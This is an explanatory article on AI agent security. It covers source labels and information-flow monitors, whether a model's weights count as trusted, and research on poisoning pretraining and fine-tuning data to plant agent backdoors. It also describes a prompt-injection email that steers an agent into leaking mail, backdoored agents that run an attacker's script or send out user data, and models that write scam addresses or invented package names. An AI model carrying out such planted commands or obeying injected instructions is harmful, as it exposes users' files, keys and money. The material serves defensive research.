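# Can an AI agent trust what its own model remembers? Source labels, poisoned training data and agent security

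## Source labels, and text a model writes from its weights

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions for someone, such as reading mail, editing files or sending data to a website. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write text meant to steer the agent. One type of defence therefore labels each piece of data with its source and blocks risky actions that depend on outside data.

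A language model can state facts that appear nowhere in its input because it learned them in training. This parametric knowledge fits badly into a scheme of source labels because it comes with no record of its source. The training data did have sources, and some of them may have been hostile. A designer still has to decide whether to label recalled text trusted, untrusted, or differently from value to value.

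### How an agent works

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights stay fixed when someone uses the model. Everything specific to the task reaches the model as context, which is the text it receives before it writes its next output.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, called the agent loop. The context is a list of messages, each with a role. A system message holds the developer's instructions, a user message holds the task, assistant messages hold what the model wrote earlier, and tool messages hold results from outside. The program joins the list into one string and passes it to the model. The model then writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular inputs,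 such as sending an email with a given body to a given recipient. The surrounding program, not the model, runs the function. It decides whether to make the call, adds the result to the list, and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final reply.

Many agents also have memory in the more ordinary sense of notes or files that are saved from one conversation and added to the context of a later one. This memory is outside the weights, and a program can attach a label to it. Each output depends only on the weights, the context and the random draw by which the model picks among likely words.

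### Prompt injection, and why defenders stopped relying on inspection

Prompt injection is an attack through the context. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as an attacker placing instructions in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to the attacker's address. If the model follows it, the agent leaks that message using permissions the user gave it for legitimate work.

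The weakness comes from how models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A database can keep commands separate from data, so programmers have a real fix for injected commands. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark part of the stream as data, which helps, but nothing inside the model enforces the marking.

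Attackers can rephrase their text to get past a filter that inspects incoming text and rejects whatever looks like an attack. OpenAI describes a 2025 email that reads like a routine follow-up on a restructuring, with action items, and that worked in half of the tests against ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that catching such a message is as hard as catching a lie, and that the filter often lacks the context it needs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to the filter succeeded more than 90% of the time against three injection detectors.

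Newer models resist attacks much better. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker with 15 tries at a fixed benchmark succeeded 1.0% of the time. An adaptive attacker with 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios succeeded at least once in 31 of them, and in 18 when detectors also screened the tool results. Anthropic calls this second test deliberately permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 5 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, with thinking and detectors on. Detectors are worth having, but they can't guarantee that an attack will fail, and some designers want that guarantee.

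### Two labels and a join

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the alternative as replacing content inspection with provenance, the record of which sources a value came from or was influenced by. The technique, information-flow control, is decades older than language models. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps: label the data, carry the labels over to any data the agent derives from it, and check the labels before each action. A monitor, which is an ordinary program outside the model, does the checking and allows or blocks each proposed tool call.

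The relevant labels here are integrity labels, which show whether an attacker could have influenced a value, rather than labels that protect secrets. The simplest scheme has two labels, T (trusted) and U (untrusted). They form a lattice, a set of labels with an order and a rule for combining them. The order is T ⊑ U, read as "T may flow to U", which means trusted data can go anywhere untrusted data can, but not the reverse. The combining rule, called the join (⊔), returns the less trusted of two labels.

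T ⊔ T = T  
T ⊔ U = U  
U ⊔ U = U

A value derived from several inputs takes the join of their labels, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Under the standard policy, as stated in *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), the monitor permits an action only if the context that produced the request and all the relevant inputs to the call have the label T.

For the Project X request, the system message and the user's message are both labeled T, so the context is T and the monitor allows the model's first call, which reads the mailbox. The result includes mail from outside, so it is labeled U. Once it joins the conversation, the context becomes T ⊔ U = U. Anything the model writes next is also U, including any call to send an email, so the monitor blocks that call or asks the user.

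The monitor does not need to recognise the attack, so it would have blocked the call even if the hostile email had been perfectly disguised. The drawback is that it would also have blocked the call if every email had been harmless.

The whole output is labeled U, even though only one sentence of it may draw on the email, because a source can influence an output without leaving visible traces. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where fragments of the source appear in the output, from implicit influence, where the source steers the decision but none of its words appear. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which inputs affected a model's output, so a designer can only assume that the output carries every label its inputs had, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out.

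This makes untrusted labels spread, a problem usually called label creep. After reading one outside email, the agent in the example can take no consequential action on its own for the rest of the conversation, even if the user's next request has nothing to do with email. Asking the user to approve every blocked action is a weak remedy, because people stop reading the approval requests. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve roughly 93% of permission requests in its coding agent.

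Better remedies keep untrusted text away from the model that plans. Costa and colleagues store untrusted tool results in named variables, so the planning model can pass an email along without reading it. A second model with no access to tools reads the content when necessary. Siddiqui and colleagues find the messages that influenced a response and generate it again from those alone. All of these methods keep the context clean, but how much that helps depends on what else goes into the output.

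### The term for the weights

In the scheme of Costa and colleagues, the model's response takes the join of two labels, one for the conversation history and one for the tool descriptions. Both belong to the context. But the output depends on the weights as well, and a complete rule needs a term for them:

label(output) = label(weights) ⊔ label(c₁) ⊔ label(c₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the items in the context. The new term can be either of the two available labels, and both cases are easy to work out.

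Suppose the weights are labelled T. Joining T to any label leaves that label unchanged, so the rule reduces to its usual form, and designers can omit the term for the weights without making an algebraic mistake. Costa and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both list the model among the things they assume to be trusted, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this assumption as one that earlier systems share. *Ghost in the Agent* similarly excludes the weights by defining a source as any tool whose return value may contain an attacker's text. That definition covers web search, email and even a tool that retrieves stored memories.

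A value that a model recalls in a clean context is therefore labeled trusted. The small programming language of Garby and colleagues is an example. It has a command that empties the conversation, and if the program has not yet branched on untrusted data, this also resets the conversation's label to trusted. If the program then asks the model a question, the answer is labeled trusted, whatever the model learned in training and from whom. This is consistent with their security proof, which compares runs of the same model, because anything planted in the weights is present in every run.

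Now suppose the weights are labelled U. Joining U to any label gives U, so everything the model writes is untrusted, even if everything in its context is trusted. Under the standard policy, the monitor would then refuse every consequential action the model proposes. Label creep begins only when the agent reads its first outside email, whereas here the agent is untrusted from the start. Hiding untrusted data in variables does not help, because the plans themselves come from a model with untrusted weights.

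There is a respectable case for the premise of this second setting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, treats the model as an untrusted component and makes no assumptions about its behaviour. It explicitly leaves open whether the weights contain a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The model therefore stays out of the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. This position limits what the guarantee may depend on, but it doesn't require the monitor to label every output U and then demand T. A designer who adopts it needs policies that can approve an action without a trusted label from the model.

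The way labels are defined also gives some support to the untrusted setting. Costa and colleagues mention a richer integrity label, the set of people who could have written a value, with the join being the union of those sets. Taken literally, the label on a model's weights would include everyone who could have contributed to its training data. For a model trained on the public web, that is nearly anyone. Labeling the weights T assumes that none of those people could have made a difference that matters. That assumption may be reasonable, but applying the label doesn't show that it is true.

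### An address from memory

Suppose a user tells an agent to send the March expense file to Ostrey, a bookkeeping service invented for this example. The agent has an upload tool that takes a file and a web address. The user has not given the address, and neither the file nor the developer's instructions contain it. The model writes one from memory and proposes the upload.

The label on that address depends only on the term for the weights. The table also includes two variants of the task for comparison, one where the user types the address and one where the agent first looks it up on a public web page.

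| How the address got into the upload call | Label if the weights are T | Label if the weights are U |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it and the model copied it | T | U |
| The agent read it on a public web page during the task | U | U |
| The model wrote it from memory | T | U |

If the weights are untrusted, the monitor blocks even the address the user typed, because the model wrote the copy in the tool call. This looks absurd, and a practical design would have to work around it.

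In the column for trusted weights, the monitor blocks the upload if the agent looks up the address but allows it if the model remembers the address. Yet the model may remember it because the same web page was in its training data. The value is then untrusted if the agent reads the page today, but trusted if the model read it a year ago during training. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds policies on the principle that a model which reads untrusted data should drop to the privilege of that data's source. Nobody applies this principle to training, and doing so would probably lead to the column on the right. Still, the asymmetry gives agents an odd incentive to guess instead of check.

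### Three questions inside the word "trusted"

An integrity label does not show whether the address is correct. An attacker's email might quote Ostrey's real address, perhaps to look convincing, and the correct address would be labeled untrusted. The model might also get one letter wrong without any attacker involved, and if its weights are treated as trusted, the wrong address would be labeled trusted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their survey of how agents record their own runs, that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it. Labels track that influence, but justifying the decision requires another kind of evidence.

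Whether the address may decide where the file goes is a question of permission, which depends on the use as well as the value. A wrong address in the text of a note is a nuisance, but using it as the destination of an upload sends the file to someone else. Costa and colleagues allow for this difference by requiring a message's recipient to come from a trusted context while letting its body draw on a web search. A person can also give permission. If the user looks at an untrusted address and accepts it, the system can record an endorsement, which is an explicit decision to raise the value to trusted after a check. The endorsement doesn't change the value's history, but the user has now taken responsibility for using it.

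An integrity label is meant to record whether an attacker could have influenced a piece of data, such as the address. For anything in the context, the surrounding program can determine this from its own logs, which show which tool returned which text. The logs have no source for the remembered address. Whether an attacker could have influenced it depends on who could write into the training data, and whether what they wrote could survive training as something the model will later repeat or act on.

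## Hidden behaviours planted through training data

Developers usually train a model for an agent in several stages, and different people can contribute data to each. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens, most of them copied from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a smaller set of good examples, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that complete a task. Developers choose post-training data more carefully, but they may buy it from contractors, collect it by running other agents on websites, or start from a model that someone else trained.

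### Who can write into the weights

Almost anyone can put text on the web, but not all of it reaches a training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left on someone else's web page would reach one, by simulating the process instead of posting on live sites. Of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl, 3.4% had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the extracted comments passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set.

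0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. Though small, 0.13% of the crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. Advertisements would not help an attacker, because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers save. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, and other developers may filter more strictly.

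### A backdoor planted in pretraining

For an attack to work, the poisoned text must also change what the finished agent does, even after the developer has trained it further on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this from start to finish in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They used the design of Qwen3, a family of open models, to train three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (learned weights). They trained each one on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned documents made up 0.1% of it in the main runs.

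The researchers then used clean post-training to turn each model into a command-line agent. They fine-tuned it on roughly 140,000 examples, trained it to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones, and finished with reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks. They assumed an attacker who could only add documents to the web text and did not know the message format the agent would later use.

The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one fixed association in the weights lets them keep changing what runs on the user's machine.

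Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string, a run of unusual characters not found in normal text, so an attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary string, any file path containing a particular company's name, which someone working there might type in a routine request. For each trigger, they ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 new requests. The table gives the results for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

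| Trigger | Parameters | Requests where at least one of 32 tries produced the command | Single tries that produced the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

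The attack grew stronger with model size for both triggers, although results varied a lot between training runs. With the ordinary string as the trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. The test checked for the command in the agent's output and did not execute it, but a second model judged that well over 90% of the commands would have worked as written.

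Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures because an attacker can reach many users and needs only one success. The single-try figures are the relevant ones for one user making one request. Together, the figures show that the backdoor's successes must cluster on a minority of requests. If the 32 tries were independent, a 1.8% chance on each would give at least one success on about 44% of requests, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The command came up about one time in six on those requests and never on the others. A reviewer who tried the right trigger on a handful of requests could therefore easily miss the backdoor.

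Ordinary testing would not reveal the poison either. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at 4 billion parameters) and about as well on shell tasks. After post-training, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent. Clean models never produced it, even when the trigger was present, so the poison caused the behaviour.

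Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and the first stage, fine-tuning, made it more active. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on only 30.2% of the ordinary-string requests, because it had not yet learned the agent's message format. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and the rate rose to 92.0%. The rate was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

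### Why stating a rule worked better than showing it

Those results come from prose documents that look like changelogs, forum answers or maintenance notes and mention as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues also tried the older method, in which each document is an invented chat transcript where the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The transcripts worked far less well, even though they resemble what the agent will later see much more closely. With the 4-billion-parameter model, they reached 3.2% for the ordinary string, against 92.7% for the prose documents, and 0.0% for the rare string, against 10.5%.

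Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns different things from the two kinds of document. From a transcript, it learns to follow one kind of message with another. Fine-tuning on many thousands of clean transcripts with other responses then overwrites that pattern. From a stated rule, it learns something about the world, namely what a certain situation requires. Clean examples of shell use never mention the rule, so they don't contradict it, and the model can later apply it in a message format that no poisoned document used.

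This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The prose documents came in 50 styles and the transcripts in only 20, so greater variety may account for part of the gap.

Other work makes the explanation more plausible. *Tell, don't show* (2023) fine-tuned models on a mixture of demonstrations and declarative statements to separate their effects, and found that the statements influence how models generalise. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that training on documents that assert a false fact often gives a model a belief that behaves like its genuine knowledge. The training does not always work, and beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world are brittle. The paper also found that it made little difference which people or institutions made the claim in the document, so a model may not favour claims from better sources.

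Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They planted a preference between two rival companies, using short questions and answers that made up 0.1% of the training text. Before post-training, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen company by 18 to 19 percentage points more than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points when the poison looked like a chat transcript and removed it when the poison was plain text. Their smallest model kept more of the effect in both formats. Variety may again be part of the reason. Graf and colleagues drew on 40 handwritten examples for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues generated about half a million different documents. The plain-text poison also still posed and answered a question rather than stating a rule.

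If the backdoor is a piece of knowledge, the planted command is recalled text, like the remembered address for the bookkeeping service Ostrey. The trigger then determines whether source labels help. A rare string has to reach the agent from outside, perhaps in a support ticket. The ticket is labelled untrusted, so the monitor blocks the command whatever label the weights have. The user types the ordinary string, so everything in the context is trusted. If the weights are trusted too, the command is labelled trusted and the monitor lets it run. In these experiments, the ordinary string was also by far the more effective trigger.

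### Number of documents or share of the data

Suppose an attack needs 0.1% of the training text. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, which few attackers could get onto the web and past the filters. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents instead, a larger corpus gives no protection.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, whatever the model's size, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents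 but worked at every model size with 250, even though those made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues also trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, which offsets the extra clean text. Clean text also hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more probably does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

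These experiments did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, or whether planting a harmful agent action takes more poisoned documents than planting gibberish. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned the language-switching model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But this training targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer can do for harmful answers in general but not for an unknown command tied to an unknown trigger.

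Hu and colleagues tested both of the missing pieces, and their results at low doses are much weaker. With 250 documents, the finished agent never produced the command in any run at any model size they tried. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the 4-billion-parameter model produced it at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of the rare-string requests, or about 14 out of 1,000, and in 0.07% of single tries. These figures come from a single training run. The model never produced the command when the same requests lacked the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect.

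Comparing the two attacks by number of documents is a little misleading, because the documents differ in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, or some 200 each. With a similar amount of text, Souly and colleagues' attack reliably produced gibberish straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues' attack occasionally produced a specific command after full post-training.

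Estimates of the effort an attack takes need the same caution. Graf and colleagues combine their 0.13% with the figure of 250 documents to estimate that an attacker would have to attempt roughly 190,000 pages. But their inserted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less text than the 250 documents in the original figure, and the real effort may be much greater.

It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents alone decides the outcome for agent actions. Hu and colleagues did further runs with the rare string, one for each of their three model sizes, using 50,000 poisoned documents each time and giving the larger models more clean text. The command appeared on 0.6% of requests for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither a constant-number rule nor a percentage rule predicts this pattern, and the middle model's rate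 was higher than in any of the three runs in which a model of that size read ten times as much poison. Results vary too much between runs to settle the question. A near-constant number is well supported for simple behaviours measured before post-training, but it remains a guess for agent actions.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Fewer people can add to fine-tuning data, but each poisoned example there seems to have more effect. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a threshold near 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

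Agents face their own version of this problem because they often learn from traces, step-by-step records of another agent at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a behaviour that sends the user's details to an outside server when a trigger appears. In one experiment, the attacker poses as a data supplier and adds poisoned traces to a set of 4,000 from a simulated shop's customer service. With 40 poisoned traces, the agent never leaked anything. With 80, it leaked on about 1% of tasks, and with 100, on 97.1%. A web-browsing agent needed at least 225 poisoned samples for any effect, and leaked on 99.1% of tasks with 454. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data.

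The attacker may not need access to the dataset. Developers often collect traces by recording a strong "teacher" agent as it works with websites and tools. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher sometimes followed them, and the records went into the training set for a smaller model. When the smaller model later encountered the same instructions, it leaked data on 100% of the customer service tasks, up from 17% before this training, and on 91.7% of the web tasks, up from 41%.

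An ordinary prompt injection lasts for one conversation, but this one became part of the weights. A monitor watching the teacher would have labelled the hidden instructions untrusted, but that label is lost once the trace becomes training data. A designer who trusts the weights then also trusts whatever the model learned from the trace. Security researchers call this kind of label loss "laundering".

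Screening missed much of the poison in the traces. Boisvert and colleagues ran four harmful-content detection models on the poisoned data. On the traces from the false supplier, none caught more than 7.8% of the poison, and the one that caught that much also flagged about half of the clean customer service traces. On the web traces that contained hidden instructions, one detector caught 69.3% with no false alarms, but it would still have let through more than 225 poisoned samples.

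### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues also tested the case where a developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor. They fine-tuned a heavily poisoned model on up to 5,000 clean examples of customer service and general tool use, and it still leaked data on more than 90% of tasks. A web agent still leaked data on every task, even after fine-tuning on a clean version of the poisoned dataset.

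Reinforcement learning did not stop the leaks either. In a separate test, it raised the share of tasks that a poisoned agent completed from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task still received the full reward.

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The programming agents in these experiments initially sent out a file of passwords and keys on all 100 test inputs containing the trigger. After 3,000 rounds of clean fine-tuning, the rate fell to 8% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for the one with 7 billion and 7% for the one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then left these rates almost unchanged, at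 7%, 20% and 8%.

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in one case and hardly any in the other, and the reason is hard to identify because the tasks, the amount of training and the dose of poison all differed. Boisvert and colleagues also counted any leak during a whole task, while Zhan and colleagues looked at a single next step, which gives the agent fewer chances to misbehave. Both groups agree about reinforcement learning, though, and clean training didn't bring the rate to zero in either case. A designer can treat a supplier's fine-tuning on clean data as some evidence against a strong backdoor from an earlier stage, but not as proof that the weights are clean.

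### From small models to frontier models

Nobody has published an experiment of this kind on a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). Poisoning one from the start would require a full pretraining run. Anyone designing an agent around such a model has to extrapolate from experiments on less capable models.

The main reason to expect the same vulnerability is that larger models have tended to be easier to poison in experiments. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, each larger model was easier to poison, with no sign of the trend levelling off, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data, the attack worked on 47% of tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model and on nearly 100% with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues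 in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, although those backdoors had been inserted by fine-tuning.

There are also good reasons for doubt. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the planted preference faded more in larger models, although their largest model was smaller than two of the three that Hu and colleagues trained. The result for Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to how a competent agent would behave, because inserting the backdoor had cut the model's score on a set of real programming problems from 33.7% to 6.7%.

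The agents in the pretraining experiment were weak too. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models exactly matched the reference shell command only 11.5% of the time. A much more capable model might retain the planted rule better, but it might also be more likely to notice that a command to download and run a stranger's script makes no sense for the task. These experiments can't separate the two effects.

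Frontier developers also use much longer post-training than reinforcement learning on 200 short tasks, and many add a stage of training on higher-quality text between pretraining and post-training. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how that stage affects poisoning. Their backdoor was a fixed string, and they did not show that an attacker could plant something more adaptive, such as a habit of writing subtly insecure code.

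The specific rates could therefore be higher or lower in a frontier model. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because it needs only training text that strangers can add to and post-training that never contradicts that text, and frontier models have both. A designer who fine-tunes a model can list the suppliers and websites behind the traces. A designer who rents a frontier model usually can't see the training data, and has to rely on the developer's checks or on scans for backdoors. These scans generally look for a trigger, so they may miss a false address that the model recalls when someone asks for it, because no trigger is involved.

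## False facts and hostile addresses recalled without a trigger

A model may give a false address in answer to an ordinary request for several reasons. Someone may have published the address so that models would learn it. A scammer may have published it to fool people, and a training crawl then collected it. Or the model may have invented it from familiar parts.

### An address that cost a user $2,500

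*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from November 2024. A user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a token on Solana, a cryptocurrency network. The first versions were harmless. The user then added that the script had to buy from pump.fun, a real trading platform with no official interface for programs. ChatGPT wrote code that called a third party's address and sent it the private key to the user's wallet. Anyone who has that key controls the wallet, so no legitimate service asks for it. The user spent several rounds fixing errors in the script with ChatGPT and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running the final version.

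The attackers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, all sites that developers use. Its wording closely matched the user's request. Chen and colleagues think the model answered as it did because the fake service fitted the request perfectly and the platform itself offered nothing suitable. The attackers may have written the documentation for developers, for models, or for both.

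### Ordinary requests made from scam sites

To test whether this was an isolated event, Chen and colleagues started from two public blocklists with about 307,000 scam addresses and kept the 28,570 pages that were still online with readable text. A language model read each page and wrote short programming requests that the page could help with, about 265,000 in total. Four earlier models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) then wrote a program for each request, without web search. The researchers checked every web address in the programs with three scam-detection services and counted a program as malicious if at least one service flagged an address in it.

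On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The figure ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. The models read no outside data, so a monitor that treats the weights as trusted would label all of these programs trusted.

But some of the requests already contained a scam site's address, and a model that repeats it is copying from its context. All four models produced malicious code for 3,150 of the requests, and 1,991 of those requests named a known scam address. A good part of the 4.24% may therefore reflect copying rather than recall.

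The benchmark separates the two cases better. Chen and colleagues started with the 3,150 requests that all four models had failed on. They kept every request that named no known scam address and a random 400 of the rest, then removed those that were not really coding tasks. They tested seven models from 2025 on the remaining 1,377.

| Model | Malicious code, all 1,377 requests | Malicious code, the 1,035 requests naming no known scam address | Requests refused |
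|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

The results hardly change when the requests that named a scam address are left out, so copying addresses from the requests does not explain them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused so many requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, it produced malicious code 22.3% of the time and GPT-5 did so 25.6% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

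Even the 1,035 requests do not test memory alone. In the paper's worked example, the request names a Bitcoin-mixing service whose name ends in ".IO", and all four earlier models wrote a web address built from that name. The models may have remembered the address or just derived it from the name.

Neither percentage is a rate for everyday use. A model wrote the first set of requests entirely from scam pages, with instructions to aim each request at its particular page. The benchmark then drew only on the 1.2% of those requests that had already led four models to write hostile addresses. Chen and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test. The results do establish that models from several companies will write hostile addresses in answer to normally worded requests, and about half of the benchmark has nothing to do with cryptocurrency. All seven models date from 2025, so the figures may not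 hold for newer ones.

### Guardrails and web search

A guardrail is a separate model or service that screens inputs and outputs for harmful content. Chen and colleagues tested three on the benchmark. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running a safety model trained to recognise malware and fraud among other things, blocked none of the requests and caught at most 0.7% of any model's malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the 3,452 malicious outputs, and Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4%. This is unsurprising, because code that calls a scam service differs from code that calls a real one only in who owns the address.

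Web search helped more. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check that the addresses in its code were safe, it produced malicious code for 29.4% of the requests, down from 50.0% without search. The figure without search was below 100% even though every request had led GPT-4o to produce malicious code in an earlier test. OpenAI may have updated the model in the two months between the tests. In the remaining failures, the search found nothing, found pages that did not expose the scam, or found evidence that the model didn't act on.

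A fake that gets into training data is usually also on the public web, where a search can find it. In the $2,500 case, a search for a way to trade on pump.fun could well have returned the attackers' own documentation. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* reports that Perplexity, an AI search service, gave a phishing page as its first source when researchers asked for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo. But the monitor does at least label search results as untrusted.

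Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address in generated code against scam databases before the user sees it. This would have caught every malicious address in their study, but only because the study counted an address as malicious when such services flagged it. Databases also lag behind the scams. The audit found 62 sites missing from one of the original blocklists, and the blocklist's maintainers have since added them.

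### Names that nobody had registered

Models also write addresses and names that no one has ever used. This is easiest to measure with software packages, because public registries list every package that exists. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. He then checked the package names in their answers against the live Python and JavaScript registries.

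Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions, depending on the model, named a package that did not exist when the model wrote it. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one such name. The best commercial models of 2024 did about as well. The one open model in this test, DeepSeek V3.2, has caught up with them. It invented 4.8% of its package mentions, against an average of 21.7% for open models in 2024. These figures are closer to everyday rates than the scam results are, because the questions were not chosen for having made a model fail before. About half the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and those produced fewer invented names than the rest, which a model had written. The models had no tools, and an agent that looks a package up first should do better.

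An invented package name is harmless at first because the command to install it fails. Once someone registers the name, the same command downloads and runs their code. Registration is free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. It is practical because the invented names are predictable, with 104 of them generated by all five models. An attacker can prompt the models, collect the names that recur, and register them before a victim's agent tries to install one.

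So far, this seems uncommon. Of the 2,282 invented package names that Churilov tracked, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

Checking that a package name exists is not enough, either. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used a classifier to flag 179 suspicious package names in the output of coding models that run on a user's own computer. About half were already on the Python registry, so an existence check would have passed them, though suspicious details don't prove that a package is malicious.

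Models invent facts most often about subjects that appear little in their training data. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the command to download a software project by name. The command must include the name of the account that owns the project. The models got it wrong 0.9% of the time for five famous projects created before 2019, and 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the account did not exist, so anyone could have registered it. A small firm like Ostrey, the fictional bookkeeping service, probably resembles the recent projects more than the famous ones.

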